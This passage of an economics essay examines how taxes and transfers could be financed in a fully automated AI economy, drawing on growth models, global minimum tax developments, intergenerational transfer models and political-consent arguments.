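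The loss of 2 to 3 percent is a poor guide to full automation. In this model, labour still earns 40 percent of income in 2060, so lower investment does less lasting harm to growth than it would in an AK economy.

### Countries that own the machines and countries that import them

Many people who would want transfers live in countries with little capital to tax. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up under full automation, because their main advantage has been labour that better equipment could make more productive. Without that advantage, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only a little, and foreigners often own them. In South Africa, for example, foreigners own about half.

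*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country whose residents own the AI it uses with a country that pays foreign owners for it. In the importing country, AI companies charge more than their services cost to provide, and about 13 percent of national output leaves each year as licence fees. An ordinary corporate tax doesn't collect any of this money because local businesses deduct the fees as a cost. A 15 percent tax on robots' income raises revenue equal to 1.5 percent of output, while a 10 percent levy on AI revenue earned in the country raises 3.7 percent.

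If nobody taxes the fees, foreign owners use them to buy local businesses and eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital, compared with about half under the levy. If residents own the AI, the fees stay in the country, and a wealth tax can apply to the people who receive them.

The accounting in Wossnig's model is careful, but most of the main results follow from its assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the licence fees rather than estimating it. The 70 percent figure depends on the assumption that foreign owners spend all their fee income on local assets. If they spend it on the country's exports instead, their ownership share falls to zero, although the country then has less to invest. The levy collects the same amount wherever the servers are because Wossnig defines it as a tax on local revenue. The model also bounds output, so it can't show how such taxes would affect explosive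 growth.

Voters in an importing country may want large transfers, but most of the owners they would like to tax live abroad, so the country can't tax their wealth or income. World diversion could therefore be much smaller than what the world's voters want.

### How strongly investment responds to taxes now

Older research measured how taxes affect foreign direct investment, which includes building new facilities abroad and buying existing foreign companies. *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2001) compared 25 studies and found that, on average, a tax rate one percentage point lower attracts 3.3 percent more investment. *FDI and Taxation*, a later review of 704 estimates, put the typical response at about 2.5 percent and found publication bias in the literature.

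By these figures, a tax rate 10 points higher would reduce a country's inward investment by a quarter to a third. If all investment in the AK economy responded that strongly, growth there would fall from 25 percent a year to between 15 and 17.5 percent. If owners couldn't move their capital abroad and had a σ of 0.5, the same tax would lower growth only to about 23 percent. Most of the difference would be added to growth in other countries.

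Total foreign investment is an imperfect measure because it includes takeovers of existing companies, which build nothing new. Keen and co-authors looked instead at tangible investment across borders, such as buildings and equipment. They found that other countries' tax rates affect it about as much as the host country's own rate, as one would expect if companies compare locations. The tax on an investment that only just pays for itself had little effect. Companies seem to respond more to the headline rate, perhaps because moving real activity also lets them move profits.

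When a tax change raises or lowers investment in one country, investment elsewhere can move in the same direction. Dyrda, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, found that the American tax cuts of 2017 encouraged American multinationals to invest more in intangible assets, such as technology, which also raised output at their foreign subsidiaries. Foreign companies expanded in the United States and invested more in intangibles at home. A tax rise could have the opposite effect and reduce investment in several countries at once.

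All these estimates come from economies in which companies still need workers and customers nearby. They show that capital already moves in response to taxes, though far from completely, and they may understate how readily it would move if companies no longer had that need.

### Taxes that don't depend on where the machines are

A country can tax what its residents buy, wherever it was made. A robot owner in Lyon pays French consumption tax on a new kitchen whether her robots work in France or in Texas. A tax on residents' worldwide capital income would also cover her earnings from Texas, if foreign banks and companies reported them. She could escape either tax only by moving abroad herself.

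Some rich people would move abroad. Wossnig cites a study that found that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 percent. That suggests most of them stay, but a one-point wealth tax is much lighter than the 91 percent consumption tax in the earlier two-group economy. A country where a few people owned most of the machines could lose much of its tax base if only a handful of those owners left.

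Importing countries can't rely on taxing the owners' consumption, since the owners live elsewhere. They can tax AI companies' local sales, as Wossnig's levy does. Foreign owners bear the levy only if they accept lower profits. If the companies raise prices instead, local buyers pay it, and a government that uses the money for transfers is partly taxing the people it wants to help.

A tax on consumption or sales would raise little from a colony of robots in orbit that used all its output to build more robots.

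Scarce sites and energy would make some capital less mobile. Suppose machines earn 40 percent a year in most places but 50 percent in a country with cheap power and room to build. That country could tax away up to a fifth of the return before owners would earn more elsewhere. But the advantage lasts only while good sites are scarce. Trammell and Patel expect that if capital became perfectly mobile, taxing urban land would add little to the roughly 5 percent of output that taxes on natural resources could raise.

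Governments could also restrict exports of the equipment that a low-tax country needs. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 for national security reasons. Countries that make chips, or the machines that produce them, could in principle supply only places that agreed to a minimum tax. Such controls might work well early in automation, while few companies can make the equipment. A country that already had enough robots could eventually build its own chip factories, so the threat would weaken over time.

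### The global minimum tax in late 2026

The 15 percent global minimum tax is the closest thing to an agreed floor under taxes on capital. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. More than 135 countries and territories accepted the plan in 2021, and the first of them began applying it in 2024. If a group pays less than 15 percent in a country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

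More than 60 countries and territories now apply the global minimum tax rules, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. Saudi Arabia will introduce its own version in January 2027, according to Ata's (2026) *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*. Ireland, long known for low corporate taxes, expects to collect €5 billion from the minimum tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

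In *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) examined 223 tax systems and found that three of the largest economies, the United States, China and India, had taken no substantive steps to adopt the global minimum tax. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement for countries with their own minimum taxes, and so far only the United States qualifies. Other governments can still tax low-taxed profits that American groups earn on their territory, but they can no longer collect the tax that a third country chooses not to collect. A country trying to attract American AI companies could therefore still offer them very low rates, though the companies would remain subject to the American minimum tax.

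Koch and colleagues found that the long decline in corporate tax rates has slowed since 2021, but that countries now compete through incentives tied to real activity. Under the 15 percent global minimum tax, certain cash tax credits count as income for the company, not as a tax cut. Suppose a company earns $100 million, pays $15 million in tax and receives a $10 million credit. Its tax rate under the rules is $15 million on $110 million of income, or 13.6 percent. Leaving aside other exemptions, the company owes only another $1.5 million to reach the minimum, although its tax after subtracting the credit was just $5 million.

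The minimum tax also exempts some profit, based on a company's payroll and tangible assets. Under the agreed schedule, the exemption for assets falls to 5 percent of their value by 2033. At today's returns, that can cover most of the profit from an ordinary factory. If machines earned 40 percent a year, it would cover only an eighth of their profit, and the minimum tax would amount to about 13 percent of all income from capital. In the two-group economy described earlier, a 13 percent tax that no owner could escape would raise roughly a tenth of output, about as much as the larger proposals for basic incomes would cost. It would lower growth from 19 percent to between 16 and 17 percent.

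Evidence on how the tax affects investment is still limited. The OECD's working paper *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. Those above it paid higher effective tax rates in 2024, but the OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. One year is too short to settle the question, because companies plan large projects well in advance.

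Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location*, expect a larger effect. They calculate that the tax will reduce multinationals' investment by 3.2 to 11.2 percent, mainly because shifting profits to tax havens, which used to lower the cost of investing, will be less worthwhile. The range is wide because published estimates of how strongly investment responds to taxes differ more than threefold.

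They also find that the tax slightly widens the gaps between effective tax rates in 34 OECD countries, since companies in high-tax countries used to save the most by shifting profits. But the OECD estimates that gaps between tax rates worldwide will shrink by 19 to 25 percent. Both findings could be right, because the OECD's figure includes tax havens, where rates rise most.

Governments are also negotiating over which countries may tax cross-border sales. The 2021 agreement included a plan to give more taxing rights to the countries where customers live, but governments never put it into effect. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have asked the OECD for a plan to continue this work. United Nations members are also negotiating a tax convention with a protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN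 Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Such rules would matter most to countries that import automation.

Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI could help governments detect cheating on an agreement and credibly promise to punish it. But the temptation to stay out would also grow, because a country that attracted most new investment could come to dominate the world economy within a decade or two. An agreement would be most likely to last if governments reached it before any country pulled that far ahead.

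## When transfers and public spending raise growth

Of the ways to finance transfers described so far, a steady consumption tax does the least harm, since it leaves growth unchanged. Some programmes, however, could raise growth. Public spending does so if it makes machines more productive and private investors wouldn't have paid for it. Transfers do so if the recipients invest more of the money than the payers would have, if their purchases put idle machines to work, or if the payments keep voters from blocking construction.

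### Public services that make machines more productive

Robert Barro's *Government Spending in a Simple Model of Endogenous Growth* (1990) explains how a rising tax rate can first speed growth up and then slow it down. Alesina and Rodrik built their model of workers and capitalists on it. In Barro's model, output depends on private capital, K, and on the public services that the government supplies each year, G:

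Y = B K^(1−a) G^a,

where B is a constant and a measures how much the services matter. If a is 0.2, 1 percent more services raise output by 0.2 percent. The government pays for the services with a tax that takes a share t of output, so G = tY. Putting tY in place of G and rearranging gives the output of each unit of capital:

A = Y/K = B^(1/(1−a)) t^(a/(1−a)).

For any given tax rate this is an AK economy, but A rises with the tax, because machines produce more when power lines, roads and courts work well. If people invest 60 percent of what the tax leaves them, growth is

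g = 0.6(1 − t)A − δ.

A higher tax raises A but reduces the share of output that people can invest. An extra dollar of services adds a/t dollars to output, so raising the tax increases growth until t equals a, where the last dollar of services adds one dollar. In Barro's model, households choose how much to save instead of investing a fixed 60 percent, but growth peaks at the same tax rate.

The table uses illustrative values: a is 0.2, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and a dollar of capital yields 62.5 cents a year when the tax is 20 percent.

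| Tax spent on services (percent of output) | Output added by the last dollar of services | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.00 | 20% |
| 10 | $2.00 | 23% |
| 20 | $1.00 | 25% |
| 30 | $0.67 | 24% |
| 40 | $0.50 | 22% |
| 50 | $0.40 | 19% |

Growth changes little near the peak, so a government that overspends on useful services by 10 percent of output reduces growth by only about one percentage point. Transfers that people spend on consumption reduce growth more. If the government raised the tax from 20 to 30 percent and spent the extra revenue on these transfers, growth would fall from 25 to 21 percent. If it kept the tax at 20 percent and paid for the same transfers by halving public services, growth would fall to 20 percent. Voters' demands for transfers can therefore reduce growth more when the government meets them by cutting useful services than when it raises taxes.

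Full automation would change which spending raises growth. Schools and hospitals make workers more productive today, so much of the spending on them is investment, even though national accounts record teachers' pay as consumption. Once output no longer depends on human labour, a better-educated or healthier population wouldn't produce more. Education and medicine would still be worth having, but they would be consumption, like travel or theatre.

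Power grids would still count as investment. A public grid raises growth only if private companies would have built too little, which is likely where a line must cross thousands of properties or where a single company could overcharge everyone connected to it. The case for public research is stronger because rivals can copy a discovery without paying for it, so companies spend less on research than it is worth to the whole economy. Courts and police help production as long as they protect machines and contracts. Armed forces also help until they are strong enough to deter attack, but further military spending mostly uses up output.

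Measured returns to public investment are positive but modest. In a 2014 review of several decades of research, Pedro Bom and Jenny Ligthart found that 10 percent more public capital raises output by about 1 percent on average. If that figure applied to Barro's model, a would be about 0.1 and growth would peak when the government spent about 10 percent of output on productive services. But the estimates come from economies that depend on workers, and automated production may need far more electricity and far fewer commuter roads.

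### When only workers save

A transfer from old to young can raise investment when only the young save. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) gives a numerical example. Everyone lives for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half their wages, which they invest in the machines and skills that will support them in old age. Machines and skills last for one period, and the old leave nothing to their children.

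Machines that do the same work as the unskilled young suddenly become ten times as productive. Output nearly triples at once, from 18 to 52 units. But the young now compete with much better machines, so their wages fall from 5.1 to 2.5. The income of the old, who own the machines, rises from 13 to 49, and they consume all of it.

The next generation is the first to be harmed, because the young saved only 1.3 units instead of 2.6 and so left it half as much capital. Output drops to 28 and wages to 2. Saving then falls to 1 unit and stays there, and output settles at 23. That is still higher than before the machines improved, but investment has fallen from 14 percent of output to 4.5 percent. For every later generation, the harm is about as large as losing a fifth of its consumption at every age, because the extra income in old age doesn't make up for being poorer when young.

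Whether output itself ends up lower depends on the exponent on the combined work of machines and unskilled people in the production function. The paper's text gives 0.5, but the published figures fit 0.6. With an exponent of 0.5, output would fall from 17.5 to about 14, much as it does in Trammell and Korinek's simplified version.

Sachs and Kotlikoff then have the government, when productivity jumps, take about a fifth of the machines from the old. These machines earn 6.3 units. The government gives 6.1 of that to the young and uses the rest to replace the machines. It does the same in every later period. The young now have 8.6 units instead of 2.5, and they save half.

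| Period | Output without transfer | Invested without transfer | Output with transfer | Invested with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines improve | 18 | 2.6 | 18 | 2.6 |
| When they improve | 52 | 1.3 | 52 | 4.6 |
| One generation later | 28 | 1.0 | 94 | 3.7 |
| Long run | 23 | 1.0 | 77 | 3.7 |

The output figures with the transfer are recalculated from the model's equations, because the paper's table repeats the no-transfer figures in their place. Payers would have consumed every dollar (p = 1 in the diversion formula) and recipients consume half (r = 0.5), so each dollar transferred adds 50 cents to investment.

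All generations end up better off than before the machines improved, but the old generation that pays the levy consumes 43 units in old age instead of the 49 it could have had. It would have to accept that loss or be outvoted. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) finds the same conflict in a model of careers. When machines that are barely worth adopting take over junior jobs, fewer people train for senior ones, and long-run output falls. Any policy that prevents this hurts workers who are already senior, because they gain from the change. This mechanism no longer matters once machines do the senior jobs too.

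Full automation strengthens the case for transfers from old to young. If the young earn no wages and inherit nothing, they can't buy machines from the old, and the old consume the capital stock. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli showed in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (1992) that this kind of economy may fail to grow even when its technology would allow it, and that redistribution to the young can start growth. Suppose $100 of machines turns into $1,000 of goods and usable machines over a generation. If the government gives the young $400 of that and they save half, they can buy $200 of machines, so the capital stock doubles each generation.

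In reality, the owners of large fortunes usually leave companies and shares to their heirs, so the money reaches the next generation's investors without government help. As long as they do, a transfer to the young lowers investment, as in the ordinary case. Sachs and Kotlikoff's result is best read as a warning about economies where owners spend down their wealth. An ageing country in which pensioners owned most of the capital could come fairly close to this. Trammell and Korinek point out that an investment subsidy could also make up for too little saving.

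The 2015 paper *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs, reaches a similar result through software. At first, a technology that makes code last longer raises demand for code, along with wages and saving. Then the stock of old code grows so large that it competes with the people who write new code. Their wages fall, they save less, and the stock of physical capital shrinks. In one simulation, which Imas describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level, while capital falls by 65 percent. People in that simulation save a fifth of their income, but if they save 85 percent, welfare rises permanently.

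*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also finds that better robots are more likely to hurt later generations when people save little. In some versions of the model, small improvements do harm but large ones eventually raise welfare. The problem is therefore less worrying in a scenario of explosive growth, which would require very large improvements.

Ownership also affects investment. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) simulates households that save partly to protect themselves against losing skilled work. Automation reduces the capital stock when ownership is concentrated, old equipment quickly becomes obsolete and displaced workers struggle to retrain. It increases the stock when ownership is broad, obsolescence is slow and the productivity gains are large. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the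 two cases. But the simulations can't show how much broader ownership alone would add to investment, because the cases differ in several ways at once and Bayraktar chose the strength of the obsolescence and retraining effects instead of estimating them.

A policy that raises welfare does not necessarily raise growth. Benzell, Kotlikoff and LaGarda find that a universal basic income can let every generation in a region benefit from automation, whereas forcing companies to use the advanced technology can raise output but make people worse off.

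### When the people with money have enough

A different argument is that machines could stand idle because the people who want their products can't pay for them. Imas gives the example of an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, and total demand falls to 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but the owners have no reason to produce more than 200.

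A numerical example shows how a transfer could help. Households spend a fixed 38 units whatever their income, plus 90 cents of each dollar workers earn and 20 cents of each dollar owners earn. When workers receive 60 percent of income, people spend an average of 62 cents of each dollar on top of the fixed amount, and output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, and this average falls to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise fixed spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

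If transfers restored the old 60–40 split of income, the same formula would give an output of about 105. This calculation isn't in Imas's essay, but it follows from the model. The transfers would double output without reducing investment, because idle machines would produce the extra goods.

But the model leaves out investment. Owners who don't want more fish can pay for more machines, and building machines also uses labour, materials and other machines. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version. To keep output at 100 after automation, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear, and calculates that output would instead fall to about 37.

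But in the AK economy that grows by 25 percent a year, people invest 60 percent of output because each new machine pays for itself within a few years. Saving on a scale that would cause a slump in Imas's model makes growth explosive in the AK model. The models differ in whether the new machines would be worth building.

A shortfall lasts only if owners have little desire to consume more and would still rather hold money or safe bonds than machines at the lowest interest rate that banks and governments can offer. Even then, it lasts only if the government does not step in by spending, sending people money or pushing up inflation.

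The floor on interest rates is the hardest condition to meet in a fast-growing economy. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, cash earns a real return of −2 percent. Ignoring risk, investors who can always hold cash would buy machines whenever they expected them to earn more than that. Where machines earn 40 percent, expected returns would have to drop by 42 percentage points before a shortfall could persist. This might happen for a while if every company expected its customers to disappear, but it is harder to imagine it lasting for decades, because companies that make chips, robots and power stations sell mainly to other companies that are expanding.

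Growth could still end if owners had enough of everything and saw no purpose in building more. They would have to be uninterested in more goods, research, influence, space travel and their heirs' wealth. In that case, transfers would keep growth going by giving the income to people who still wanted things.

Imas thinks advanced AI probably won't shrink the economy, because wages would have to fall extremely far for that to happen, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably respond before output fell. But Imas expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of forecasts, and suggests giving everyone an unsellable stake in a public fund.

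Transfers should go to people who will spend the money when weak demand leaves machines idle, and to people who will save it when saving is weak because the young can't afford to invest. Broad ownership of capital could help with both problems, as Imas notes, though its effect on each would depend on how much of the income people reinvested.

### When companies automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why companies would keep laying off workers if they knew the layoffs were destroying their own market. In their model, several identical companies sell to the same customers, many of whom work in the industry.

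Suppose a worker earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. Automating the task saves the company $70. The laid-off worker replaces only 30 percent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its competitors lose the rest.

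Automation also gets harder as it spreads. If fitting AI into the work costs $1 more per task for each percentage point already automated, each company stops at 66.5 percent, where the extra cost equals the remaining gain of $66.50. If the companies could act together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35 percent. All ten companies and their workers would earn more. But each company gains by automating further whatever the others do, so it has little reason to keep a promise to hold back.

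A basic income doesn't change this decision, because it raises every company's sales by the same amount however many workers that company lays off. A tax on profits doesn't change it either. At a rate of 25 percent, a company keeps three quarters of the savings and bears three quarters of the costs, so it stops automating at the same point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task. In the example, a tax of $31.50 would make each company bear the full cost of the lost sales.

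If payments that go only to laid-off workers replaced all of their lost income, companies would lose no sales and would automate 70 percent of tasks without harming each other. Such payments would make fast automation less harmful and slightly faster.

The finding about basic income is mildly reassuring for growth, since it means a basic income wouldn't discourage companies from automating. The finding about profit taxes is weaker, because the model covers a single period in which nobody accumulates capital. It therefore leaves out the main way such taxes reduce growth, which is by making saving less rewarding.

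The case for slowing automation also depends on where profits go. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks if owners spend some. In their version without integration costs, and with the numbers above, automation no longer reduces sales once owners spend half their profits in the industry. If the industry stands for the whole economy, buying machines also counts as spending, and owners in a booming economy might well put nearly all their profits into goods or machines. The model also measures losses in money, but when AI produces more per task, prices fall, and people can be better off even if total sales are lower.

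### Paying for political consent

Transfers could also protect growth by making automation acceptable to people who would otherwise stop it. Voters who expect to lose their wages and get nothing in return might ban new data centres, tax machines out of existence or riot.

Transfers could help growth by securing consent to expansion. In the economy that grows by 25 percent a year, diverting 10 percent of output to transfers delays a hundredfold rise by between four and five years. The transfers would therefore speed growth up overall if they prevented a five-year halt to expansion, or removed a one-in-three risk of a 15-year halt. If the government financed them with a consumption tax that left investment unchanged, preventing even a short halt would be a net gain.

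The same reasoning applies to owners' fear of seizure. In the earlier example, a 10 percent yearly risk of losing everything reduced growth twice as much as a yearly tax of 5 percent of capital. If paying the tax removed the risk, growth would be five percentage points higher overall. In general, each percentage point of such a tax raises growth on net if it lowers the yearly risk of seizure by more than one percentage point. These calculations are illustrative, and they assume that transfers win consent.

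There is some evidence that income support reduces unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that in European countries from 1919 onwards, cuts in public spending tended to bring more riots, demonstrations and strikes, while tax increases had little effect. Thiemo Fetzer found that poor monsoon rains in India led to less violence than they had before the government began guaranteeing paid work to rural households. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti reported in 1996 that more unequal countries tended to be less stable and to invest less, though their comparison of 71 countries can't rule out other causes.

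Workers have also delayed automation by force. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of the early 1830s. Bruno Caprettini and Voth found that riots were more common where farmers had adopted the machines, and that this link was weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. Many of the labourers were already entitled to poor relief, so a small payment may not be enough to win workers' consent to automation.

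Current opposition to data centre construction gives some reason to doubt the conjecture that a basic income would keep voters from limiting AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns in the United States, counted $64 billion of data centre projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents objected mainly to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. A national basic income would address none of these, but cheaper power or a share of the revenue for the towns that host data centres might.
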